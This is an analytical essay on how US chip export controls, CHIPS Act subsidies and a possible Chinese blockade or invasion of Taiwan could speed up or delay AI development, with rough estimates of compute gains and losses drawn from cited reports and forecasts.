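Thane Ruthenis would accept almost any American mistake that delayed advanced AI by years. Ruthenis made this argument in a discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), a blog post that attacked the Trump administration for loosening chip controls. Ruthenis thinks it would be great to slow only the United States, or everyone, but bad to speed up other countries without slowing the United States, as would happen if OpenAI gave its models away. Selling American chips abroad slows the United States and speeds up others. Ruthenis thinks even this could be good, because others would use the chips less well or wouldn't use them to pursue AGI.

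When memory is scarce, selling newly made H200s to China does reduce the world's compute, as Ruthenis's argument requires, but it would delay American developers by only months. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026. If Nvidia had made 2 million from memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s for Americans, American developers would have lost about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the compute in the United States. That would have delayed them by about two months. A three-year delay would require them to lose more than 99% of their compute. China would have doubled its compute from 2 million H100-equivalents and advanced by about five months.

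Ruthenis also assumes that China prefers to follow and has little wish to race. The commenter sanxiyn replied that DeepSeek was founded to overcome China's reluctance to innovate, and that its models' design was original. Ruthenis regards the design as optimisation rather than a new idea, but optimisation may be enough to keep a rival close. Ruthenis concedes that keeping chips in Western hands would make a later ban on AGI research easier to enforce, but would give up that advantage to gain a few more years. Chip sales would gain months at most, so the trade-off looks much worse.

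Mowshowitz wrote that people who put winning the race first should at least "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this advice was the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation. He thinks people in AI safety often decide that a bad outcome is inevitable and then push others towards it. In his view, someone who wants AI to slow down has no reason to correct a government that is racing badly.

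Mowshowitz doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence soon. Another commenter, orthonormal, defended him by saying he was showing readers who do want to win the race that their own goal requires chip controls. This explains the post but doesn't fully answer Ngo, since an argument written for people who want a race may still strengthen their case for one.

alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more specific reason why controls could prevent cooperation. China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position, so an agreement to stop would probably have to set the same limit for both countries. The bigger the American lead, the more the United States would have to give up, while the controls make Chinese leaders more suspicious. The writer suggests that this may be why the superpowers agreed nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or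 less caught up. That is a single comparison, offered tentatively. The United States and China did announce a dialogue on AI in September 2026 with the controls still in place, though talking is much easier than agreeing to stop.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic argues that a close race is the greater danger. It says that if Chinese developers were just behind, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres and prevent developers from copying American models through distillation. It believes this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength.

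The size of that lead depends heavily on whether methods spread. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. At fivefold growth a year, that is a lead of about 18 months. If China also gets every improvement in algorithms, the lead falls to about 10 months, so chip controls alone might not reach Anthropic's target. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

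It's also unclear whether anyone would use the extra time to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American companies keep releasing much more capable models and their lead keeps growing. The paper recommends faster adoption of AI in democracies as well as tighter controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs more chips than it can get. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to question whether a company would use a two-year lead over China to slow down when American rivals were only months behind.

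Critics quoted in Transformer reject the idea that China is racing towards AGI. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The government hasn't gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious state effort would probably require. The critics fear that American talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said the White House's plan to win a race for "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

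The critics may be partly describing an effect of the controls. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers to put everything into scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. With more chips, some of them might race. DeepSeek's founder reportedly wanted far more processors for a frontier model than he received. If other Chinese developers have similar ambitions, the controls are holding back real competitors, and lifting the controls would bring those developers closer to the frontier without giving the American leaders a reason to slow down.

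## Do chip subsidies slow AI or add to it?

Chip subsidies are unlikely to slow AI. They speed it up if companies build fabs that they wouldn't otherwise have built, and make little difference if companies build the same fabs in Arizona instead of Taiwan. American subsidies have probably moved more capacity than they have added, and most of the effect on AI will come around 2030 or later.

### How the CHIPS Act pays for fabs

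The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Congress responded in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department gives most of the manufacturing money as grants, and can also make or guarantee loans. It pays each grant in stages, as the company finishes buildings, installs equipment and reaches agreed levels of production.

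A company can also subtract part of the cost of a fab and its machines from its tax bill. Congress raised this investment tax credit from 25% to 35% in 2025. It applies only to fabs whose construction begins before 31 December 2026. A fab for 2-nanometre chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. If all that spending qualified, the credit for one fab could be worth about $9 billion to $12 billion, which is about as much as the $11.6 billion in grants and loans that TSMC can receive for its whole Arizona site. The credit is therefore probably the stronger incentive for new projects.

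Companies that accept grants must agree not to significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The act exempts older types of chips that mainly serve the Chinese market. If a company breaks the agreement, the Commerce Department can reclaim the money. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have awards and own fabs in China, so the condition helps hold China back whether or not their American fabs succeed. Its extra effect is probably small, because export controls already limit the machines those companies can install in China.

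### Awards, renegotiations and government shareholdings

*Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Commerce Department had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 49 projects by July 2026. About 59% of the money awarded by January 2025 was for the most advanced processors and 20% for the most advanced memory. The nine projects added since then have little to do with AI chips. Most will produce metals, magnets or chips that control electric power.

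The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion by April 2026, including $7.9 billion to Intel. In March 2025, President Trump asked Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, and his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted grants to cover no more than 4% of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron got below that figure by promising to invest more, without giving up any money. The department has changed the terms of 14 companies' awards, in many cases only to revise requirements such as childcare for employees.

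Intel's terms changed the most. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the company's shares, then worth $8.9 billion, in exchange for its grants. GAO found that the Commerce Department also removed the construction and production milestones Intel had not yet met. The department declared all six of Intel's projects complete because the company had already spent as much as its award on eligible costs. Intel had earlier postponed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the fab if it couldn't find more customers. The government now owns part of Intel but can no longer withhold grant money if Intel fails to build. The deal was partly meant to keep Intel making chips for other companies, and if it does, it could still add to the supply of chips.

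The $11 billion for research has achieved less. The Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of it, including $7.4 billion for a national research centre, saying the centre's operator had been set up illegally. GAO estimates that this wasted at least two years of planning. The department also cancelled or paused awards for research on advanced packaging. It has since given $150 million to xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV lithography. Such work is unlikely to affect the supply of AI chips before the 2030s.

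### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, broke ground in April 2021 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. By then its fabs in Taiwan had been making 3-nanometre chips, a generation ahead of Arizona's, for about two years.

| Arizona fab | Process | Volume production | Most advanced process in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | 3 nm, since late 2022 |
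| Second | 3 nm | Planned for the second half of 2027 | 2 nm, since late 2025 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | Planned by the end of the decade | A14, planned for 2028 |
| Fifth | Not announced | No date | Unknown |

The first two fabs were both delayed. In July 2023 TSMC said it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment, and postponed production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025. It then agreed with local unions to bring in some specialists from abroad, and production started slightly ahead of the revised date. TSMC had planned to open the second fab in 2026 (TSMC 2022). It postponed the opening in January 2024, partly because it didn't know how much CHIPS money it would get, then moved it to an earlier date as orders for AI chips grew.

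The prospect of a subsidy can therefore delay a fab in the short term, if the company waits to see what it will get. Samsung also postponed its Texas fab while it waited for an award. TSMC has since learned to build faster abroad. The work now takes four or five quarters, down from about six, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), though the first Arizona fab took up to three years.

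The City of Phoenix reports that the first fab's yields match those in Taiwan, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab was already contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. However, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from the fab would cost AMD between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan.

Much of what TSMC makes in Arizona isn't for AI. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from there in 2026 for its phones, tablets and watches, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). But TSMC also began making Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors there in 2025, using a 4-nanometre process.

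Those processors still have to be packaged in Taiwan before anyone can use them, because TSMC has no packaging plant in Arizona. TSMC began early work on building one in 2026, and two should reportedly open by 2028 (Electronics360, *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs*, 2026). The American packaging company Amkor has postponed its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. Until these plants open, Arizona can add to the number of AI processors but can't supply finished AI chips by itself.

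### How much faster would AI advance?

The effect on the pace of AI depends on how much of the Arizona capacity is additional. Hartware reports that TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips to be in the United States by 2030. The table shows how far that capacity would bring AI development forward under three assumptions. It uses the earlier formula with two rates of compute growth, because growth might be slower by then.

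| Share of the US capacity that TSMC wouldn't have built elsewhere | Gain if compute grows 5x a year | Gain if compute grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One-third | About 3 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| All | Under 3 months | Under 5 months |

These figures depend on the number of AI chips rising in proportion to TSMC's advanced capacity, which would also require enough memory. The memory maker Micron has postponed its first New York fab from 2028 to late 2030. While memory is scarce, a subsidy that got a memory fab built sooner could do more for AI than a subsidy for another processor fab.

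Some of the Arizona capacity is probably additional. CNAS reported in May 2026 that customers had booked all of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before construction began. According to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, has said he is concerned about whether Taiwan can supply enough electricity for the company's expansion there. Taiwan's government says there is no need to worry. If a lack of electricity does limit that expansion, some Arizona fabs will make chips that TSMC couldn't have made in Taiwan.

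But TSMC limits its expansion mainly because it fears building more than customers will buy. Wei told investors that adding up every customer's forecast would exaggerate the real demand. TSMC doesn't seem to be short of money. It earned a profit of about $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion over the year, about twice all the direct funding awarded under the CHIPS Act to 24 companies over several years. If TSMC first decides how much capacity the world needs and then chooses where to build it, subsidies mostly affect where it builds.

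Higher costs could offset part of any gain. If TSMC spent a third of its budget in Arizona, and each dollar bought a sixth less capacity there than in Taiwan, its total new capacity would be about 6% lower. That would delay AI by just under two weeks at fivefold growth. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since TSMC can afford to spend more and the tax credit covers much of the extra cost.

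Moving experienced engineers from Taiwan to Arizona could also slow expansion in Taiwan, but there are no public figures on how much. The US worker shortage could get worse. The American chip industry's trade association expects companies to have trouble filling 67,000 of the jobs they create by 2030.

### How much investment was additional?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The CHIPS Act Has Already Sparked $450 Billion in Private Investments* (2022) credits the act with far more private investment than the act cost. The association represents companies that receive the subsidies, and it counts projects announced since spring 2020, when members of Congress first introduced the bill. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab more than two years before the act passed. The company may have expected a subsidy, since federal officials were already urging chipmakers to build in the United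 States, but its decision can't have depended on the act's final terms.

Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, used employment records to compare counties that already had chip factories with similar counties that didn't. They estimate that the act created 15,000 to 16,000 chipmaking jobs, and that hiring began to rise before the act became law. They reject the global chip shortage of 2021 as an explanation for the increase, because the shortage began earlier and employment growth in Canada and Germany didn't speed up at the same time.

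Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *Comments and Discussion*, doubts that the act caused all of this growth. American chipmaking employment rose by about 20,000 between May 2021 and the end of 2022, then stayed flat and began to fall in late 2024, around the time of the first awards. German employment followed a similar path once he removed jumps caused by officials reclassifying factories. He also notes that the comparison counties had almost no chipmaking jobs, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened without the act. He suggests that the shortage may have required new capacity somewhere, and the promise of subsidies ensured that companies built it in the United States. In that case the act would have created American jobs without adding to the world's supply of chips.

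Jobs are also a poor measure of chip production. Wu and Liu, in *Where the CHIPS Fall*, studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have opened new fabs. They found no measurable change in chipmaking employment through 2025, because cuts at Intel offset TSMC's hiring. The county was nonetheless producing more advanced chips. Chipmakers spend six times as much per worker on buildings and equipment as the average manufacturer, so they can add a lot of capacity while hiring few people.

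The government didn't always ask whether a subsidy was necessary. GAO's list of the criteria officials used to choose recent projects includes whether a factory making materials or equipment could go ahead in the United States without help. The list has no such criterion for chip fabs, although officials did examine companies' expected profits when they set the size of awards. Even for a fab that did need help, the question was whether it would be viable in the United States, not whether the company would otherwise have built it in another country.

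Intel postponed its Ohio fab despite having the largest CHIPS Act grant, which is some evidence that subsidies can't create capacity without customers. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward when demand for AI chips rose. This suggests that the AI boom has done more than the CHIPS Act to increase the world's chipmaking capacity, and that the act has mainly increased the American share.

### Tariffs and the trade deal with Taiwan

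A tariff on imported chips can also move fabs, by making chips from Taiwan more expensive in the United States. American buyers, rather than taxpayers, then pay for the move. In March 2025 Trump called tariffs a better incentive than the CHIPS Act, and in January 2026 his administration reached a trade deal with Taiwan. Under the deal, a Taiwanese company that builds fabs in the United States can import a quantity of chips free of national-security tariffs, depending on how much American capacity it is building.

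The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's latest commitment, announced in July, to this deal, though the department has an interest in claiming the credit. The commitment raised TSMC's planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion. TSMC gave no timetable and said the pace would depend on demand, so it could slow down if the AI boom ended. When the company broke ground on its fifth fab on 4 December, Trump gave the total as $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion. The approaching tax credit deadline may also explain why TSMC started the fab that month.

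A broad tariff on AI chips would be the measure most likely to push AI development out of the United States. If a 25% tariff applied to every imported AI chip, a developer with a fixed budget could buy a fifth fewer for its American data centres. If its computing power were growing fivefold a year, that would set it back by about seven weeks. But the developer could avoid the tariff by installing the chips in another country, and buyers abroad would take any chips it gave up. The world would have as many AI chips as before, but fewer of them would be in the United States.

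### Do subsidies answer one another?

Other governments also pay for fabs, and several increased their support soon after the United States did. The European Union, which aims to make a fifth of the world's chips by 2030, brought its own Chips Act into effect in September 2023. South Korea raised its tax credits for chipmakers in 2023 and 2025. Japan offered TSMC large grants to build in Kumamoto before the American act passed. The 2021 shortage worried all these governments, so each might have acted even if the others had not.

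China set up its national chip fund eight years before the CHIPS Act, so its programme doesn't fit the idea of a subsidy race either. The government added a third round of about 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2024, when export controls gave it a stronger reason to spend than American subsidies did. Chinese subsidies are more likely to add to the world's supply, because they pay for fabs that foreign chipmakers wouldn't have built.

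Subsidies elsewhere compete for the same few companies. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for a fab in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025 because it lacked customers. TSMC has plenty of customers and is expanding in several places at once. It plans to start new 3-nanometre lines in Taiwan in early 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Kumamoto in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). It is also building a fab in Dresden.

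If demand weakened, governments would bid against one another for a fixed number of fabs, and their subsidies would mostly cancel out. Even while demand is strong, if ASML couldn't make enough of the EUV machines that new fabs need, a subsidised fab in one country would get machines that a fab in another would have used.

### Insurance and legal control

Fabs outside Taiwan could keep some AI chip production going if a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's exports. Hartware reports that about 20% of TSMC's capacity could be outside Taiwan by 2028. In such a crisis, these fabs would help AI production little until the American packaging plants open, because processors made in Arizona would have nowhere to be packaged. Production abroad would also reduce any slowdown in AI that people hope a crisis would bring. Some people in Taiwan also fear that fabs abroad weaken the island's protection.

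Edoardo Campanella and John Haigh argued in the Taipei Times in 2025 that the United States should strengthen its own chip industry rather than rely on export controls, which they thought had encouraged Chinese innovation. They cited an industry forecast that the United States would have almost 30% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032, and China only 2%. More American fabs would make the United States less vulnerable to a loss of supply but wouldn't reduce China's compute.

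Fabs on American soil also give Washington more legal control over chips, mainly over their production. The government could order an American fab to ration its output or give priority to certain customers, which it can't do directly in Taiwan. This would make it easier to slow frontier AI through fabs in Arizona than through fabs abroad, if it ever wanted to. Domestic fabs add little to its power over exports, because it can already restrict exports of Nvidia's chips wherever TSMC makes them. As long as the processors still go to Taiwan for packaging, Taiwan's government could also block their supply.

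The subsidies also give the government a financial reason not to slow the industry down, because it would lose money if chip sales fell. It is the largest shareholder in Intel, and in July 2025 it had agreements to share unusually high profits from 27 of the 40 projects it was funding, though it has since dropped two of these.

These effects will take years. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach mass production. On that schedule, the fab that TSMC started in December 2026 would begin mass production between late 2029 and late 2031. Developers would then need one to two and a half years to install the chips and create models with them, so the first models to benefit would appear between late 2030 and mid-2034.

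## What would defending or losing Taiwan do to the pace of AI?

Deterring an attack on Taiwan keeps AI development moving by protecting the supply of chips. A blockade or war would slow AI, by months if the fabs survived and probably by years if they didn't. Unlike export controls on China, it would hold back American developers too, but it would also do enormous human and economic harm. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war could cost $10 trillion, about 10% of the world's output in 2024. That is far more than the economic cost of the pandemic or the war in Ukraine.

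### Does anyone want to slow AI this way?

People who want to defend Taiwan for the sake of its chips usually want faster American AI. In May 2026, Benard and Feith argued in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* that a country determined to win the AI race can't let its chief rival control the industry the race depends on. They wrote just before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and they wanted Trump not to treat Taiwan as negotiable.

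Some people who worry about advanced AI have noticed that losing Taiwan would delay it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that a conflict would almost certainly slow AI and that forecasters should allow for this. It treats war as a danger to plan for and doesn't recommend it. People online occasionally ask whether destroying fabs could pause AI, but they pose this as a grim hypothetical. No prominent supporter of slower AI seems to have proposed leaving Taiwan undefended.

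A delay caused by war would also be hard to use well. According to the essay, if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, there would probably be secret government projects, attacks on data centres and little room for safety research or cooperation.

Defence protects the chip supply mainly by preventing an attack. The technology analyst Ben Thompson remarks in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that foundries "don't do well in wars". Taiwan and its allies could defeat an invasion and still lose the fabs.

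### How are Taiwan and its customers preparing?

Taiwan has held larger and more realistic military exercises and tried to speed up its purchases of asymmetric weapons, which let a weaker side make an invasion costly. The United States continues to sell it arms, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025). The Economist Intelligence Unit considers likely American intervention the biggest deterrent to an invasion, as quoted in Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*

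StrategyPage's *China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese economists and trade experts are looking for ways to keep the island supplied if China imposes an unannounced blockade.

No government seems to hold a large reserve of AI chips. Based on Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, enough chips to cover a three-month interruption would cost roughly $100 billion. They would lose value as better chips came out, and while chips are scarce, storing them would leave fewer for developers. A reserve would therefore slow AI slightly in peacetime but reduce the shock in a war.

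Companies have put more effort into production outside Taiwan. A 2023 briefing about a possible Chinese invasion shocked the heads of Nvidia, Apple and AMD, according to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*, and chip designers eventually persuaded TSMC to spread its production more widely. But TSMC's Arizona fab will depend on packaging in Taiwan until about 2028. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system also relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

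The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that fourteen governments, including those of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, had signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on chip supply chains by April 2026. Taiwan supports the declaration but isn't listed as a signatory.

In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan could deter Beijing by threatening to demolish its fabs during an invasion, because Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons. Demolition would also damage Taiwanese morale and might give the United States less reason to help.

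They find sabotage more credible as a last resort. A fab has many delicate parts, such as the photomasks that carry a chip's pattern, and staff could quietly damage enough of them to stop production. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that even if China seized the "golden hen", it would get no golden eggs.

Taiwan or its allies could also evacuate the engineers whose knowledge is hardest to replace. Yadav and Reason think this is unlikely, because someone would have to identify these engineers and get them out during a war, and the engineers would have to be willing to return to the fabs later if needed.

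### What would a blockade stop?

A blockade would stop finished chips from leaving Taiwan only if China closed the airspace as well as the ports, because chips are light enough to go by air. BladeAI, a Chinese company, has published a simulation that includes both, according to Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*. The simulated attack starts with an early-warning radar, followed by Patriot missile batteries and two air bases, and BladeAI estimates that China could neutralise much of Taiwan's defence in 48 hours. The company was promoting its software to a Chinese military academy, so the estimate is poor evidence of what China's armed forces could do.

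During a blockade, TSMC's fabs might keep running for a while, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and TSMC needs foreign chemicals, spare parts and technicians. If TSMC kept producing chips, it could store them and ship them when the blockade ended, so developers would get the same chips late. If the power failed, TSMC might lose the wafers partway through production. Since a chip takes about three months to make, a six-month blockade could then leave customers without new chips for about nine months.

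AI companies could still train and run models on the chips they already have. The leading developers use less than half of the world's compute, so they could try to rent or buy more from other users. Doubling their compute this way would match the growth they normally get in about five months. Other companies would lose access to those chips, and there would be few replacements for chips that failed.

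The shortage would take at least a year to affect new models. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms, though more slowly than if their chip supply were still growing.

After a short blockade, TSMC would probably recover before anyone else could replace it. Getting a chip design to work at another manufacturer takes years, as Thompson notes in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, so most of TSMC's customers would do better to wait. If China only inspected ships and let some cargo through, chips might cost more and arrive late without slowing AI development much.

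### What if a war destroyed the fabs?

China could destroy the fabs with missiles even if it never landed troops. TSMC's main sites are in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, in the north, centre and south of the island, so an accidental strike on one would leave the others intact, but a deliberate campaign could hit all three.

If the war didn't spread to South Korea, its companies would still make memory, and advanced processors would become the scarcest part of an AI chip. New processors would come first from Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs. Nvidia could start with Samsung, which has made chips for it before.

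Even so, Nvidia would have to outbid Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs to Samsung's process, order new photomasks and wait for yields to improve. It couldn't move TSMC's process into an Intel fab, because the two companies arrange their machines, materials and transistors differently. Samsung's contract chipmaking business would also need to grow about twelvefold to replace TSMC's. AI companies could outbid phone makers for some of the remaining capacity, so the supply of AI chips would probably recover faster than the supply of chips as a whole.

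The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the delay, assuming the world's output of new compute would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. If other fabs could soon supply a fifth of what the world would otherwise have produced, and then grew at that rate, new compute would run about 21 months behind schedule. If they could supply only a tenth, the delay would be two and a half years.

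### Could China use the fabs after an occupation?

An occupation would end normal exports to American companies, whether or not China could run the fabs. Yadav and Reason say ASML's machines might not work for even a day without someone to manage them, and TSMC's engineers might refuse to cooperate or might already have left. Since China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, an occupied TSMC would also struggle to stay at the cutting edge.

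China could gain a lot from Taiwan's fabs even if it ran them below full capacity. If it made a tenth as much compute there as Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026, it would add about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, more than its present stock. But those processors would need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which South Korea and the United States would presumably refuse to supply. Huawei's 2026 output of chips with memory that is probably Chinese is only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, even counting chips that use slower memory. China would therefore be short of memory after seizing the fabs until its own memory makers expanded.

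Much depends on whether other countries would keep refusing to help China. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments would maintain them for long, because the sanctions would hurt everyone involved. The existing controls give mixed evidence. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but it is lobbying against an American bill that would tighten controls on older machines.

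If China occupied Taiwan but couldn't run the fabs, the recovery would be much the same as if they had been destroyed. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign sites would expand first. Occupation could even be slightly better than destruction for the rest of the world if experienced engineers escaped and went to work at the expanding fabs.

### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates run from 20 months to 15 years, partly because they measure different things.

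| Estimate | What would recover | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 months | Other chipmakers would catch up with TSMC | Their own fabs and suppliers still work |
| Three to five years | Replacement fabs would reach mass production | Builders can get machines and experienced engineers |
| About 15 years | World chip production would recover from early-2000s levels | Taiwan loses its whole chip industry, including suppliers |

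*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* takes the 20-month figure from a linked report and doesn't explain the calculation. The wording suggests that the figure measures the technology gap between TSMC and its rivals. That gap could now be small, since Samsung and Intel had 2-nanometre products on the market before TSMC did. Making such chips in TSMC's quantities, with as few defects, would take longer, so 20 months looks optimistic as an estimate of when AI companies would have their normal supply back.

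The essay also quotes the 15-year figure, which comes from a 2022 newsletter article. Its author assumed that war or an embargo would destroy Taiwan's chip industry, that replacing it would cost trillions of dollars, and that engineers would need many years to relearn what their Taiwanese colleagues knew. An industry expert interviewed for the article expected a setback of at least a decade. The article gives no model for these figures and covers all kinds of chips.

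TSMC's overseas fabs now produce wafers in large volumes, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, so some of the company's knowledge would survive a war in Taiwan. AI companies also have far more money to spend on new fabs than they did in 2022.

The middle estimate is four years, the time that TSMC's chairman says a new fab needs to reach mass production. That could be too short in wartime. By one 2022 count, TSMC owned half of all ASML's machines, so ASML might have to replace a large share of the machines it has ever built while every chipmaker wanted new ones at once. Companies might also delay building until they knew whether the war would spread. But existing fabs elsewhere could supply some AI chips in the meantime. Four years is a reasonable working figure, though the true figure could be much lower or higher.

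### How likely is a conflict?

Forecasting sites give substantial odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, though most of the available figures are about a year old. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) asked users of one such site, Metaculus, for the probability of an invasion by several dates. The Metaculus figure for the start of 2028 was 20% in July 2025 and had halved by November.

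| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Invasion by 2030 | 30% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Invasion by 2035 | 41% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion by 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full blockade by 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full blockade by 2035 | 70% |
| Manifold, a prediction market | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |

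Only 90 people had answered the blockade question, compared with 886 for the invasion question. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* is the source of the Manifold figures, and its author had bet that 22% was too high.

These forecasts allow a rough calculation of the expected delay, the average over all the possible outcomes. Suppose the chance of an invasion before 2030 is 20%, and that every invasion costs the world Taiwan's fabs and delays AI chip production by 48 months. Suppose there is another 20% chance of a six-month blockade without an invasion, which delays production by nine months. Then:

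expected delay = 0.20 × 48 + 0.20 × 9 = about 11 months

The expected delay is about 6 months using the 20-month recovery estimate instead of 48 months, and just over three years using the 15-year estimate. Someone who trusts the more cautious specialists might put the chance of an invasion at only 5% and of a blockade at 10%, which would lower the expected delay to about three months.

By the same arithmetic, deterrence could speed up AI. In the main example, cutting the risk of invasion from 20% to 10% would bring chip production forward by nearly five months on average. That is more than most estimates of the gain from subsidies for Arizona, but estimating the effect of any particular defence policy requires guessing how much it reduces the risk.

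The average describes an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. In the example, there is a 60% chance of no delay and a 20% chance of a four-year delay. The calculation also measures chips rather than AI abilities, and better algorithms could make up for some of the lost chips. Not every invasion would destroy the fabs, and a war in 2029 wouldn't delay anything developers had already achieved.

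### Who would gain ground?

At the start of a conflict over Taiwan, the United States would have about seven times as much installed compute as China. It would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down harder on smuggling, and Chinese companies would probably lose access to most of the chips they rent abroad. China might seize the licensed H200s stored in Hong Kong, though it would need enough electricity to run them.

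China's chip production would fall less than America's supply from Taiwan, unless the United States bombed Chinese fabs or a blockade cut off their materials. But China's production is small. If American developers received no new chips and China kept adding 500,000 H100-equivalents each year, China would need about 24 years to match the 14 million H100-equivalents now in the United States.

In practice, both countries would expand chip production. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 alone would roughly match America's present stock. Meanwhile, the United States could add chips from Arizona and Intel, but few advanced ones until it had enough packaging capacity. If China increased its memory production quickly and American fabs were slow to start, China could overtake the United States in the early 2030s. If Chinese memory makers struggled, the American advantage could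 last much longer.

A war over Taiwan could shrink the American lead over China in AI models sooner than the lead in chips. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so if a chip shortage slowed American developers, Chinese developers would have more time to catch up, even if the United States still had most of the compute.

### Does the silicon shield still work?

Export controls and subsidies could each weaken the silicon shield. Export controls leave China with fewer of TSMC's best chips to lose, and subsidies for fabs in Arizona could eventually leave the United States with less to lose as well.

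Taiwan tries to preserve its importance by limiting what TSMC can move abroad. Thompson says that TSMC must follow a government directive not to export its newest processes, and that Taiwan sees the company as leverage to ensure an American defence. TSMC's schedule fits this, as each Arizona fab with an announced process will start at least one generation behind the fabs in Taiwan. But TSMC does its research in Taiwan, so it would probably introduce new processes there even without the limits.

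The limits hardly reduce the number of AI chips in peacetime. Because of them, though, a war would cut off the supply of the best chips first, and production abroad would resume with older processes.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China would gain most from cutting off Taiwanese chips while the United States still depends on them. Each new American fab reduces that gain, so China could decide to act before the fabs are ready. They don't expect the United States to be meaningfully independent of Taiwanese chips before 2030. On this view, subsidies could raise the risk of war for a few years and then lower it.

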